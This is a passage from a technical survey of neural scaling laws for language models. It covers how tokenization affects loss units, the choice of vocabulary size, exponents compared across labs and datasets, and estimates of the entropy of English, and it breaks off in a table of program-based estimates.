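When C is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the reducible loss falls as C^(−α), while for C far above d it falls as C^(−(α+β)). The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Here β is the change in slope, not the data exponent, and if it is negative, the loss falls more slowly after the break. Each additional break adds three constants.

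Caballero's team accept that a curve with enough constants can fit anything, but they say their formula also extrapolates well, which a merely flexible curve need not do. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) agrees that the formula's predictions are reasonable but argues that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain, so a single best curve is not enough.

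*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several quantities at once, with extra terms for overfitting and badly chosen training settings. Caballero and colleagues prove that, with enough breaks, the formula can approximate any continuous positive function as closely as desired, so a good fit to past runs is no evidence that loss follows it. To limit overfitting, they choose the number of breaks by fitting some of the available runs and predicting others, then test on runs they kept aside.

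On held-out runs from Hoffmann's data, the unified law had a typical error of 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the additive law. On eight of nine language tasks, it was the best formula tested. The way the formula combines its terms seems to help. Flexibility alone cannot explain its lower error, because a simpler broken law that can approximate just as many functions had an error of 1.0% on Hoffmann's runs.

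The comparison is less decisive about power laws than it appears. A version of the formula without the terms for overfitting and training settings also had an error of 0.4%, so those terms added little in this test. The test also left out the coupled law, which adds only one constant to the additive law. The additive law had smaller errors in Meta's tests on Hoffmann's data. Those tests used different held-out runs and a different measure of error, but the choice of test clearly affects how poorly the additive law appears to perform.

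Another reanalysis, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), found a smaller advantage for a curve that bends. It fitted loss surfaces to the recovered Chinchilla runs with at most 4 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of 23 larger models. A log-quadratic surface, whose slope on log-log axes can change with scale, had an average error of 0.79%, compared with 1.34% for a power law. The recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.4%. The result supports some curvature within the range of the data but not a quadratic law at every scale, because a quadratic curve that flattens will eventually turn upward.

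Broken laws, however flexible, also cannot predict the curve beyond a break unless the fitted points come close enough to it. Caballero and colleagues found this limit even in a simulation without noise, using a toy problem in which a small network makes no visible progress for hundreds of steps and then improves quickly. A smooth trend in small runs therefore cannot rule out a change of slope at a much larger scale.

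## Tokenizer experiments and the units of loss

Loss in nats per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text as well as on how well the model predicts it. Comparing losses between models with different tokenizers, or the constants in laws fitted to those losses, therefore requires a common unit.

### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most language models use byte pair encoding to split text into tokens. Computers store text as bytes, with one byte for most characters in English and several for characters in many other scripts. The method starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen. In English, "t" and "h" might merge early into "th", and "th" and "e" later into "the".

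A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same text takes fewer of them. Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, give these averages:

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 1.00 | 256 |
| Llama 2 | 3.74 | 32,000 |
| GPT-2 | 4.16 | 50,257 |
| Llama 3 | 4.36 | 128,000 |

Enlarging a tokenizer's vocabulary shortens the tokenized text, but the gains diminish quickly. In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that going from 1,000 to 2,000 vocabulary tokens shortened a test set of 2.3 billion characters by 140 million tokens, while going from 256,000 to 257,000 shortened it by only 0.7 million.

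Longer tokens are harder to predict because each one covers more text. Suppose one model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 as a single token, a loss of 3.22 nats. Another model splits the word in two, giving "choc" a probability of 0.05 and then "olate" 0.8. The two models predict the word equally well, since the product is again 0.04 and the total loss is again 3.22 nats, but the second model's average loss is 1.61 nats per token.

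The second half of a word is often easy to predict. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a model that predicts single bytes had a loss below 0.1 bits on 57% of the bytes in their test text. For a model with ordinary tokens, called subwords, the share was 16%. When they averaged the byte losses over the text that each subword covers, the two loss distributions nearly matched.

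### Bits per byte

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the raw text, which is the same for every tokenizer:

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

A loss of L nats per token equals L/(b ln 2) bits per byte, where b is the average number of bytes per token in the test text and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. The largest model in Greene's test compressed news articles to 7.5% of their original size. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so the model's loss was 0.60 bits per byte.

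Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token at 4.0 bytes per token, and another has 2.3 nats at 4.8 bytes. The first has a loss of 2.0 / (4.0 × ln 2), or 0.721 bits per byte, and the second has 0.691. The second model predicts the text better, with about 4% fewer bits per byte, despite its higher loss per token.

Tao and colleagues saw the same reversal in real models. Among models that differed only in their vocabularies, those with a higher loss per token tended to do better on seven benchmark tasks. Comparisons between different developers' models therefore need some correction of this kind. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, for example, Ivanov adjusted for the tokenizer when comparing 19 models that anyone can download.

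The value of b has to be measured on the test text itself. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured 4.57 bytes per token for the Llama 3 tokenizer on plain English, compared with 4.36 in Lee's table. The models should also get the same number of bytes of context. If each gets 2,048 tokens, the one with longer tokens receives more of the preceding text, which makes prediction easier. Even bits per byte can't be compared between languages, because some need more bytes to express the same content.

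### Effect on the constants of a fitted law

Converting to bits per byte divides every loss by the same number, k = b × ln 2. The additive law becomes

L/k = E/k + (A/k)/N^α + (B/k)/D^β

Converting the loss from nats per token to bits per byte divides the irreducible loss E and the coefficients A and B by k = b ln 2, where b is the average number of bytes per token. The exponents α and β stay the same, as does the exponent along the compute frontier. If Hoffmann's tokenizer averaged 4 bytes per token, E would go from 1.69 nats per token to 0.61 bits per byte, and A from 406 to 147. Counting the training data in bytes too would multiply B by b^β, again without changing β.

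The effect looks larger in a law without a constant. Kaplan and colleagues wrote theirs as (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c equal to 8.8 × 10^13. At 4 bytes per token, the same law in bits per byte has an N_c of about 1.3 × 10^8, because the conversion multiplies N_c by k^(1/0.076).

The exponents stay the same only if k is the same for every run in the fit. If the larger models in a series have larger vocabularies, b grows with N, and the loss per token falls more slowly than the predictions improve. A series that changes tokenizer partway, as OpenAI's did, has a jump at that point.

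Training a new model with another tokenizer changes the unit of loss, but it also changes the number of parameters, the compute per byte and the amount of text that a given budget covers, so the exponents can change too. Very small models are the most sensitive because the token table makes up most of their parameters, which was also a factor in the dispute between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), a study of models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, therefore used a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens and compared exponents, not losses, with earlier work.

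### The best vocabulary size

Tao and colleagues looked for the vocabulary size that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. They trained transformers of six sizes, with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary. They tried ten vocabularies at each size, from 4,096 to 96,256 tokens, and used training sets of 4 billion to 201 billion characters.

To compare vocabularies, they used a normalized loss:

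L_u = −(1/T) Σ ln [p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) / p(x_t)]

Here p(x_t) is the token's overall frequency. A value of −3 means that the model typically gives the actual token about 20 times the probability it would have based on frequency alone. The normalized loss had a correlation of 0.99 with bits per character, but this was across models of very different sizes, so the best vocabulary could still differ slightly between the two measures.

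The best size is a compromise. Tao and colleagues approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × (N + Vd) × H × f(V)

where N leaves out the vocabulary parameters, V is the vocabulary size, d is the width, H is the number of characters and f(V) is the number of tokens per character. By their formula for f, doubling V from 32,768 to 65,536 shortens the text by about 6%. For the model with 33 million parameters and a width of 512, the bigger table outweighs this saving, and compute per character rises by 26%. For a model with 2.87 billion parameters and a width of 3,200, it falls by 2%. A large vocabulary also contains many rare tokens, which a short training run shows to the model too few times.

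Three methods of estimating the best vocabulary size gave similar predictions. The first used the best runs at each amount of compute, the second used the compute formula, and the third fitted an additive law with an extra term for vocabulary parameters. In the first two, the best number of vocabulary parameters, Vd, grew roughly as N^0.83. Part of that growth comes from the width d, which is greater in larger models, so the vocabulary size V grows more slowly.

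| Parameters outside the vocabulary | Predicted best vocabulary |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 37,000–43,000 |
| 7 billion | 60,000–67,000 |
| 70 billion | 212,000–231,000 |
| 300 billion | 356,000–389,000 |

Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, had a vocabulary of 32,000, about a seventh of the predicted size. But the model is about 60 times the size of the largest one in the fit. The formula for f(V) also stops falling near a vocabulary of 218,000 tokens, so around the predicted size a larger vocabulary saves hardly any tokens.

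The direct tests used much smaller models. For a model with 2.87 billion parameters trained with 2.3 × 10^21 operations, raising the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens increased average accuracy on seven tasks from 50.3% to 51.6%. This result supports a modest increase in vocabulary size for models of that size, but it does not test the figure for 70 billion parameters.

Limisiewicz and colleagues reached a different conclusion by changing only the length of tokens. They disabled 90% of the Llama 3 vocabulary but kept its parameters, so the average token shrank from 4.57 to 3.71 bytes. At 10^19 operations, the full vocabulary had the lower loss, 1.064 bits per byte compared with 1.082 for the reduced one. At 2 × 10^21 operations, the advantage of longer tokens had disappeared, and the losses were almost equal, at 0.848 for the full vocabulary and 0.847 for the reduced one.

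The two results are compatible if large models can use large vocabularies mainly because the table takes up less of their compute, not because they benefit more from long tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues also point out that Tao's team gave every model the same context in tokens, which favors large vocabularies.

### Separate input and output vocabularies

A language model uses its vocabulary at both the input and the output. The input table maps each token to a vector, and looking up a row takes almost no compute, however long the table is. The output layer computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the compute it needs grows with vocabulary size.

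In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, a ByteDance study, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested input and output tokenization separately. They first used an artificial language with three characters. Reading three characters at a time helped models of every size tested, while predicting three at a time helped a model with 85 million parameters but hurt one with 2.4 million.

The experiments on real text used the ordinary tokenizer but added input embeddings for sequences of two or three tokens. The model still predicted the same tokens, so its loss could be compared with an ordinary model's without converting units. With an input table of 12.8 million rows, a model with 400 million parameters matched the training loss of an ordinary model with 1 billion.

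In a series of models that differed only in the number of rows m, the loss after 500 billion tokens followed

L = 2.6754 − 0.0256 log₁₀ m

Each fourfold increase in m lowered the loss by 0.015 nats. Between 20,000 and 12.8 million rows, the loss fell by less than 3%, too little to distinguish a logarithmic law from a power law.

A larger model improved by a similar amount, 0.076 nats compared with 0.082, so the extra input vocabulary seems to lower the whole loss curve without changing its slope much. The extra vocabulary would also distort a scaling law that counted embedding parameters, because the added embedding table had 13 billion parameters and the rest of the model had 1.3 billion.

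### Scaling laws fitted per byte

Wang and colleagues fitted the same additive law to byte models and subword models, with all losses in bits per byte. They replaced N with the training compute per token, which is about 6N plus the compute used for attention, and measured the training data in bytes. They also tried predicting groups of four tokens during the first 30% of training, and adding embeddings for short sequences. The last column of the table is αβ/(α+β), the rate at which the reducible loss falls with compute.

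| Model | α | β | E, bits per byte | Frontier exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Subwords | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Bytes, both additions | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Subwords, both additions | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

In each model's own unit, the first two values of E would be about 0.6 nats per byte and 2.7 nats per token, but in bits per byte they differ by less than 2%. The frontier exponents are also close, staying between 0.21 and 0.24 across all eight combinations of tokenizer and recipe. The separate exponents varied more, with α between 0.34 and 0.49, but the recipe changed them at least as much as the choice between bytes and subwords did.

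Limisiewicz and colleagues trained many more models, 1,308 in total, with up to 7 billion parameters. Most were Byte Latent Transformers, which read and predict bytes but group them internally into longer segments. The average segment length can be set to any value without changing the vocabulary, and here it ranged from 1 to 12 bytes. The reducible loss fell with compute as C^(−0.206) for these models and as C^(−0.181) for subword models. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, since the interval for subword models, 0.135 to 0.226, includes 0.206.

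Within each family, they assumed one exponent for all token lengths, so the fit alone cannot show that length has no effect on the slope. Their measured losses suggest that the effect is small. With their fitted floor of 0.70 bits per byte, models with 1-byte segments had 19% more reducible loss than models with 4-byte segments at 10^19 operations, and 18% more at 2 × 10^21. A higher coefficient with the same exponent would keep this percentage constant.

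Lee and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a clearer difference in slope. Their byte models needed 7.9 times as much compute as subword models to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. These figures imply exponents of about 0.09 for bytes and 0.06 for subwords, and the fitted lines meet near 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

Part of this difference may come from fitting the total loss without a constant. Suppose that both kinds of model have a floor of 0.7 bits per byte and an exponent of 0.2, but byte models always have 20% more reducible loss. If the losses start at 1.18 and 1.10, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers them to 0.89 and 0.86. Straight lines through these points on log-log axes cross at about 14,000 times the starting compute, although the true curves never meet. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that omitting the constant changed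 the exponent by nearly a factor of two for six models in the open Pythia family.

The evidence so far favors a change in the coefficient over a change in the exponent. One likely reason byte models have a higher coefficient, proposed in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), is that subword models process more raw text for the same compute. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the tokenizer had only a minor effect on how losses on different datasets relate to each other, while changing the training data had a large effect.

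The best ratio of data to model size also depends on the unit used to measure data. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best ratio for English was close to 60 bytes per parameter, not counting embeddings, regardless of token length. That is about 13 tokens per parameter at 4.57 bytes per token and about 10 at 6.16, so a rule such as 20 tokens per parameter cannot be applied unchanged to another tokenizer.

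Wang and colleagues' best byte models used about three times as many bytes per parameter as their subword models, which seems to contradict this, but only the byte models had the two training additions. Without the additions, their fitted constants give about 38 bytes per parameter for byte models and 39 for subword models at 10^20 operations.

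## Exponents compared across labs, datasets and years

Published exponents for language models differ by up to a factor of five. Kaplan's exponent for compute is 0.050, while some recent fits give about 0.24. Much of this spread comes from differences in the formula, the range of the runs and the unit of loss. Researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the training text.

### The runs and the fits

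The first table describes four of the best-documented sets of runs. The DeepMind row covers the 245 Chinchilla runs that Epoch AI recovered.

| Runs | Training text | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Web pages | 768 to 1.5 billion, no embeddings | 22 million to 23 billion, unique | Up to about 10^21 |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Web pages, books, news and code | 57 million to 16.2 billion | 245 million to 318 billion | 1.4 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^22 |
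| StepFun, 2025 | StepFun's own mix | 100 million to 6.4 billion, no embeddings | 1 billion to 512 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 to 4.1 × 10^21 |
| Meta's SK-Grid, 2026 | 60% web pages, 30% code, 10% mathematics | 134 million to 4.9 billion | 316 million to 316 billion | 9.0 × 10^16 to 9.9 × 10^20 |

The second table gives the laws fitted to these runs and two others. For laws with a constant, the compute column gives the exponent along the compute frontier, which follows from the exponents for N and D. For the coupled law, the table gives kα and kβ, the exponents when the other quantity is unlimited.

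| Fit | Runs | Formula | N | D | Compute | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI | Separate laws, no constant | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 | None |
| Henighan and colleagues, 2020 | GPT-3 | Separate laws, no constant | 0.070 | | 0.048 | None |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | DeepMind | Additive | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | DeepMind | Additive | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
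| Liu and Gore, 2026 | DeepMind | Additive, fixed exponents | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.76 |
| Liu and Gore, 2026 | StepFun | Additive, fixed exponents | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.54 |
| Videau and colleagues, 2026 | StepFun | Additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Videau and colleagues, 2026 | StepFun | Coupled | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Videau and colleagues, 2026 | SK-Grid | Additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 1.75 |
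| Videau and colleagues, 2026 | SK-Grid | Coupled | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.14 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Subword models | Additive | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.86 bits per byte |

The values of E for the StepFun runs are on different scales. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, Meta's additive fit predicts a loss of 1.07 and Liu and Gore's predicts 2.30. The ratio of the two predictions changes across the grid, so a change of unit alone cannot explain the difference.

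Some labs publish runs without a full joint law. The open research project Marin trained the suite of models described in *About Delphi* at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. It has released the data behind its plots, so others can fit their own laws. Mlodozeniec and Frei refitted these runs and 133 runs that Meta used to plan Llama 3.

Many labs train several model sizes at each of a few fixed compute budgets. As *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) explains, they then fit a parabola to loss against log N at each budget, take its lowest point and measure how the best N grows with compute. Under the additive law, this growth exponent is β/(α+β), which doesn't determine how fast the loss falls. The best model size grows as C^0.5 whether α and β are both 0.3 or both 0.5, but the frontier exponent for loss is 0.15 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

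In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fitted loss against compute alone, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. The resulting exponent matches the frontier exponent only if α and β are equal. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, for example, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.133) along the frontier, but at a fixed ratio the data term falls only as C^(−0.10) and eventually dominates.

### The local slope of a law with a constant

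Kaplan's exponent for compute describes the total loss, and Hoffmann's only the reducible loss. To compare them, start from the frontier law with a constant:

L = E + aC^(−γ)

Its slope on log-log axes, with the sign reversed, is

−d ln L / d ln C = γaC^(−γ) / L = γ(L − E)/L

The exponent γ is thus multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, so the slope approaches zero as the loss approaches E. The table applies the formula to two fits of the DeepMind runs, Hoffmann's (γ = 0.154, E = 1.69) and Liu and Gore's (γ = 1/6, E = 1.76).

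| Loss, nats | Compute under Hoffmann's fit | Slope, Hoffmann | Slope, Liu and Gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 9 × 10^18 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| 2.50 | 2 × 10^20 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 1.94 | 4 × 10^23 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

At a loss of 2.5 nats, both fits have almost exactly Kaplan's slope, so exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 can describe similar curves.

With unlimited text, the local slope of Hoffmann's law for model size is 0.107 at 100 million parameters and 0.052 at 1.5 billion, and Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 lies between them. With a model of unlimited size, the slope for data is 0.118 at 1 billion tokens and 0.067 at 20 billion, and Kaplan's 0.095 again lies between them. This comparison doesn't adjust for differences in text, tokenizer and parameter counting, so it shows only that the two sets of exponents are compatible.

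*On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives evidence that the constant belongs in the law. For six Pythia models, leaving it out raised the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. According to the paper, Henighan's exponent of about 0.07 for model size would probably also change if the fit included a constant.

Local slopes also help to compare formulas. On SK-Grid, Meta's additive and coupled laws have very different frontier exponents, but their local slopes are nearly equal at a loss of 3.0 nats, at 0.068 and 0.065. At 2.0 nats, which is lower than any loss in the grid, the slopes are 0.020 and 0.045, so the coupled law predicts that extra compute will lower the loss about twice as fast.

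### The range of runs

An exponent can change when researchers fit the same formula to fewer runs. Videau and colleagues fitted an additive law and a coupled law to each full grid of runs, and also to only its low-compute edges. On the StepFun runs, using only the edges raised the additive law's α from 0.27 to 0.39, which raised its frontier exponent from 0.13 to 0.15. The coupled law's frontier exponent rose only from 0.072 to 0.073.

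On SK-Grid, the additive law's α rose from 0.34 to 0.52. Its fitted coefficient A reached 10,000, the highest value the search allowed, so an even larger α might have fitted better. The coupled law's A also reached its limit, which makes the stability of that law's exponents less impressive.

These changes are as large as many differences between labs, so a gap of 0.1 between two labs' values of α is weak evidence that their models or text scale differently.

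### Changing the model or the training text

Baidu's 2017 experiments suggested that a better network lowers the learning curve without changing its slope much. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a new form of attention, says recent studies have found the same for most changes to models and optimizers.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token models with diffusion language models, which refine a whole sequence in parallel, and found similar scaling behavior. With an improved training objective, the best diffusion method needed about 12% more compute than the next-token models to reach the same loss. However, the exact loss of a diffusion model usually can't be calculated, so the comparison uses an upper bound.

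#### Filtered and rewritten web text

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues tested whether the training text changes the exponents. They made 23 datasets, called QualityPajama, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered the pages for 14 of the datasets, for example by removing offensive content, garbled text or duplicates, or by selecting pages with many important links. For the other nine, they used a language model to rewrite pages as articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters, and in some of these datasets they mixed the new text with the original.

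They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 100 million to 200 billion tokens, using each passage only once. They then measured the loss on held-out web pages and on 16 other kinds of English text, and fitted an additive law for each dataset.

All five constants changed with the training text. The table shows some of the filtered datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents in the columns before them.

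| Training text | α (model size) | β (data) | Frontier exponent | Growth exponent of the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting web text | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.147 | 0.42 |
| Offensive pages removed | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.136 | 0.31 |
| Garbled text and code also removed | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.132 | 0.32 |
| Exact duplicates also removed | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.131 | 0.37 |
| Only highly linked pages, duplicates kept | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.120 | 0.34 |

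More filtering did not consistently raise or lower the exponents. Removing offensive pages raised α but lowered β, and later filters brought α back down. The frontier exponent varied less than either α or β, staying between 0.120 and 0.147 for all 12 filtered datasets with published values.

The changes greatly affect the recommended split between model size and data. At the compute used for Llama 3.1, the best number of tokens per parameter differs between datasets by up to a factor of 182. But this compute is about 20,000 times that of the largest run on filtered text, so small errors in the exponents could account for much of the difference.

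The ranking of datasets changes with scale because their fitted loss curves cross. A dataset that gives the lowest loss in small runs may therefore be a poor choice for a large one.

#### Real changes and fitting errors

Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. Poorly determined fits produce the same pattern. If the runs fix the size of A/N^α in the middle of their range but not its slope, a fit with a higher α needs a higher A to match them. The correlations are therefore not enough to conclude that filtering changed both constants.

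The fitted loss floor, E, was often implausibly low. Ardalani and colleagues fitted 299 combinations of training and test text, and E was below 0.1 in 59% of them. Even when the test text came from the training distribution, E fell to zero unless the fit included models with at least 2 billion parameters and runs with at least 5 billion tokens.

Ardalani and colleagues repeated the fits with a penalty that pulled E toward a value estimated from word frequencies. Only 3.3% of the fits then had an E below 0.1, and the differences between filters remained. This is the best evidence that the text itself changed the law. The penalty is somewhat arbitrary, since they multiplied the theoretical value by 0.05 to bring it into the range of the measured losses.

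The ranking of datasets also depends on the test text. When the researchers ranked the filtered datasets by any one constant, the rankings on different test texts had average correlations of only 0.32 to 0.46. The rankings of the rewritten datasets were more consistent, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.91. Some datasets had nearly identical token frequencies but quite different fits, so simple token frequencies did not explain the exponents.

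The experiment's exponents are hard to compare with those from other labs because every model used the same peak learning rate and a batch of 1 million tokens, which left the shortest runs with only about 100 steps. Earlier replications found that such settings can distort a scaling law. Comparisons between the experiment's datasets are safer, since the training settings were the same for each.

The runs also covered different token ranges. In the rewriting experiments, which used up to 200 billion tokens, unfiltered web text had a β of 0.32 and an E of 1.42. The starting text for the filters, with at most 40 billion tokens, had a β of 0.23 to 0.25 and, in one fit, an E of 0.35. The two baseline texts may not be identical, but their fitted values differ more than those of most filters differ from each other.

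The unit of loss is also uncertain. For text without garbled pages, the published constants predict a loss of about 10 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. If the unit were nats per token, this would be close to the 11.8 expected from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. A perplexity of 10 would be ordinary, so the fitted quantity may be perplexity. If so, the fitted exponents would not be directly comparable with the others here.

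#### Exponents fixed at one third

Liu and Gore argue that the training text and network design mainly change the coefficients, while general properties of language models fix the exponents. They tested this on the DeepMind and StepFun runs and on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. With both exponents set to one third, the law is

L = E + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

The Pythia fit uses the loss at 13 points during each model's training and replaces D with the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. The result was converted into a coefficient for data. As a check, each set of runs was also fitted with free exponents.

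| Runs | Used in the fit | Free exponents | c_N | c_D | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 models | Training time 0.31–0.37 | 555 | 2,178 | 60 ± 38 |
| DeepMind | 235 of 245 runs | Data 0.34 | 374 | 1,076 | 24 |
| StepFun | 324 of 404 runs | Model size 0.30, data 0.35 | 331 | 918 | 21 |

The free exponents are all fairly close to one third, even though three organizations trained these models on different text. But the StepFun exponent for model size, which has a standard error of 0.01, is about three standard errors below one third. Either the exponent is not exactly one third, or the standard error is too small, as the effects of changing the formula and range suggest.

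Besides the ten DeepMind runs with the least text, Liu and Gore left out the 80 StepFun runs with the highest loss, because they expect their law to hold only for well-trained models. They chose how many to drop by looking for the smallest standard errors in the fitted constants. Selecting runs this way is reasonable for studying large runs, but it makes the results a weaker test of the law across the whole grid.

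A close fit along the compute-optimal frontier is also weak evidence for a particular exponent. Liu and Gore fitted seven points on it from the DeepMind runs with an exponent of one sixth and a loss floor of 1.76, and reported an R² of 0.9995. Over the same range of compute, a law with an exponent of 0.12 and a floor of about 1.5 can stay within 0.03 nats of their curve, with an R² of about 0.998.

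The coefficients are sensitive to the choice of formula even when the exponents are fixed. The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)^3, so a 10% increase in c_D/c_N raises it by about a third. When Liu and Gore replaced the model-size term with separate terms for width and depth, their estimate of the best number of tokens per parameter for the DeepMind runs rose from 24 to 36.

#### Comparing the two designs

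QualityPajama keeps the model design and training settings the same, so it can show that training text changes a fitted law. It is less able to distinguish a real change in an exponent from an offsetting error in a coefficient. Liu and Gore's refits can show that one pair of exponents is compatible with several sets of runs, but they cannot isolate the effect of text because the three organizations also used different models and training settings.

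The results may conflict less than they appear to. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the text early in training and approach one third later. Ardalani and colleagues included very short runs, where this dependence should be strongest. Refitting QualityPajama without those runs, with all losses in nats, would test this directly. If the exponents for different filters then moved toward one third, the case for fixed exponents would be much stronger.

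### How closely the fits agree

In every set of runs, the loss falls smoothly with model size and data, and a power law, usually plus a constant, describes the trend well. The exponents of the additive law are mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, and its frontier exponent on the DeepMind, StepFun and SK-Grid runs is between 0.13 and 0.18. With those frontier exponents, increasing compute tenfold removes 26% to 34% of the reducible loss. Under the coupled law, the same increase removes 15% to 21%, but of a larger reducible loss.

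The coefficients and E are much less certain than the exponents. Four additive fits to the DeepMind runs put E at 1.69, 1.76, 1.82 and 1.91 nats, the last from Videau and colleagues. In fits that left all the exponents free, B ranged from 411 to about 13,000, though such differences partly cancel in the predicted loss within the range of the data.

Published exponents are also reported to more digits than their precision justifies. For a model with 10 billion parameters, raising α by 0.01 without changing A lowers the model-size term by about 21%, and raising it by 0.001 lowers the term by about 2%. Combining an exponent from one fit with a coefficient or an E from another is therefore unsafe.

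## Estimates of the irreducible loss

Researchers have estimated the irreducible loss by measuring how well people and programs predict text, and by fitting scaling laws that include it as a constant term, E.

### Entropy and divergence

A model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus the model's divergence from the true distribution. If P is the true probability of each possible next token and Q is the model's, then

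−Σ P ln Q = −Σ P ln P + Σ P ln(P/Q)

If the next word is "tea" or "coffee" with equal probability, the entropy is 0.693 nats. A model that assigns "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.916 nats, of which 0.223 nats is the divergence of the model's distribution from the true one.

Apart from sampling error, a model's loss is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text, but it gives no lower bound.

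### People guessing letters

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) defined the entropy of English as the limit of F_N as N grows, where F_N is the average uncertainty about a letter when the N − 1 letters before it are known. Tables of letter frequencies gave 4.14 bits for F_1, 3.56 for F_2 and about 3.3 for F_3. No tables existed for longer sequences, so Shannon used a person's knowledge of the language to estimate F_N for larger N.

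The subject guessed each character of an unfamiliar passage until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. The list of guess counts holds the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the guesser could rebuild the text from it. If q_i is the share of characters found on guess i, then

Σ i(q_i − q_(i+1)) log2 i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ q_i log2 q_i

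For example, if the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right otherwise, the entropy is between 0.40 and 0.72 bits.

Shannon estimated the entropy of English from guesses at the next character in 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, reduced to 26 letters and the space. With the preceding 100 characters known, his lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. He warned of considerable sampling error, and his upper bound rises from 1.8 bits at the 8th character to 2.3 at the 12th, although extra context cannot raise the true value. His proof of the lower bound also assumes an ideal guesser.

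In 1978, Cover and King asked people to bet on the next character, so that their bets showed the probability they gave to each possible character. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives the resulting upper bound for Shannon's text as 1.25 bits per character. The experiment used only twelve people and one 75-character passage, and individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character.

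Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated Shannon's experiment online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions of characters from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to them, Shannon's only subject was his wife. When they drew random samples of 100 sessions from their data, the estimated upper bound on the entropy rate mostly fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits per character and averaged 0.07 bits less than with 1,000 sessions. Small samples miss rare, surprising characters, so Shannon's estimate of 1.3 bits may be too low for a guesser of his wife's skill.

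Their final figure of 1.22 bits comes from the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character, while all the sessions together gave about 1.4. Choosing the best sessions makes sense because entropy concerns the best possible prediction, but this selection also favors easy sentences and lucky guesses.

### Programs predicting text

In *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018) trained three kinds of program on growing amounts of English news. They fitted a power law plus a constant to each program's loss, and took the constant as the loss it would approach with unlimited training text. One of the three, PPM-d, is a compression program that predicts each character from what followed the same short strings earlier.

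| Program | Lowest measured loss, bits per character | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network | 1.210 | 1.144 |
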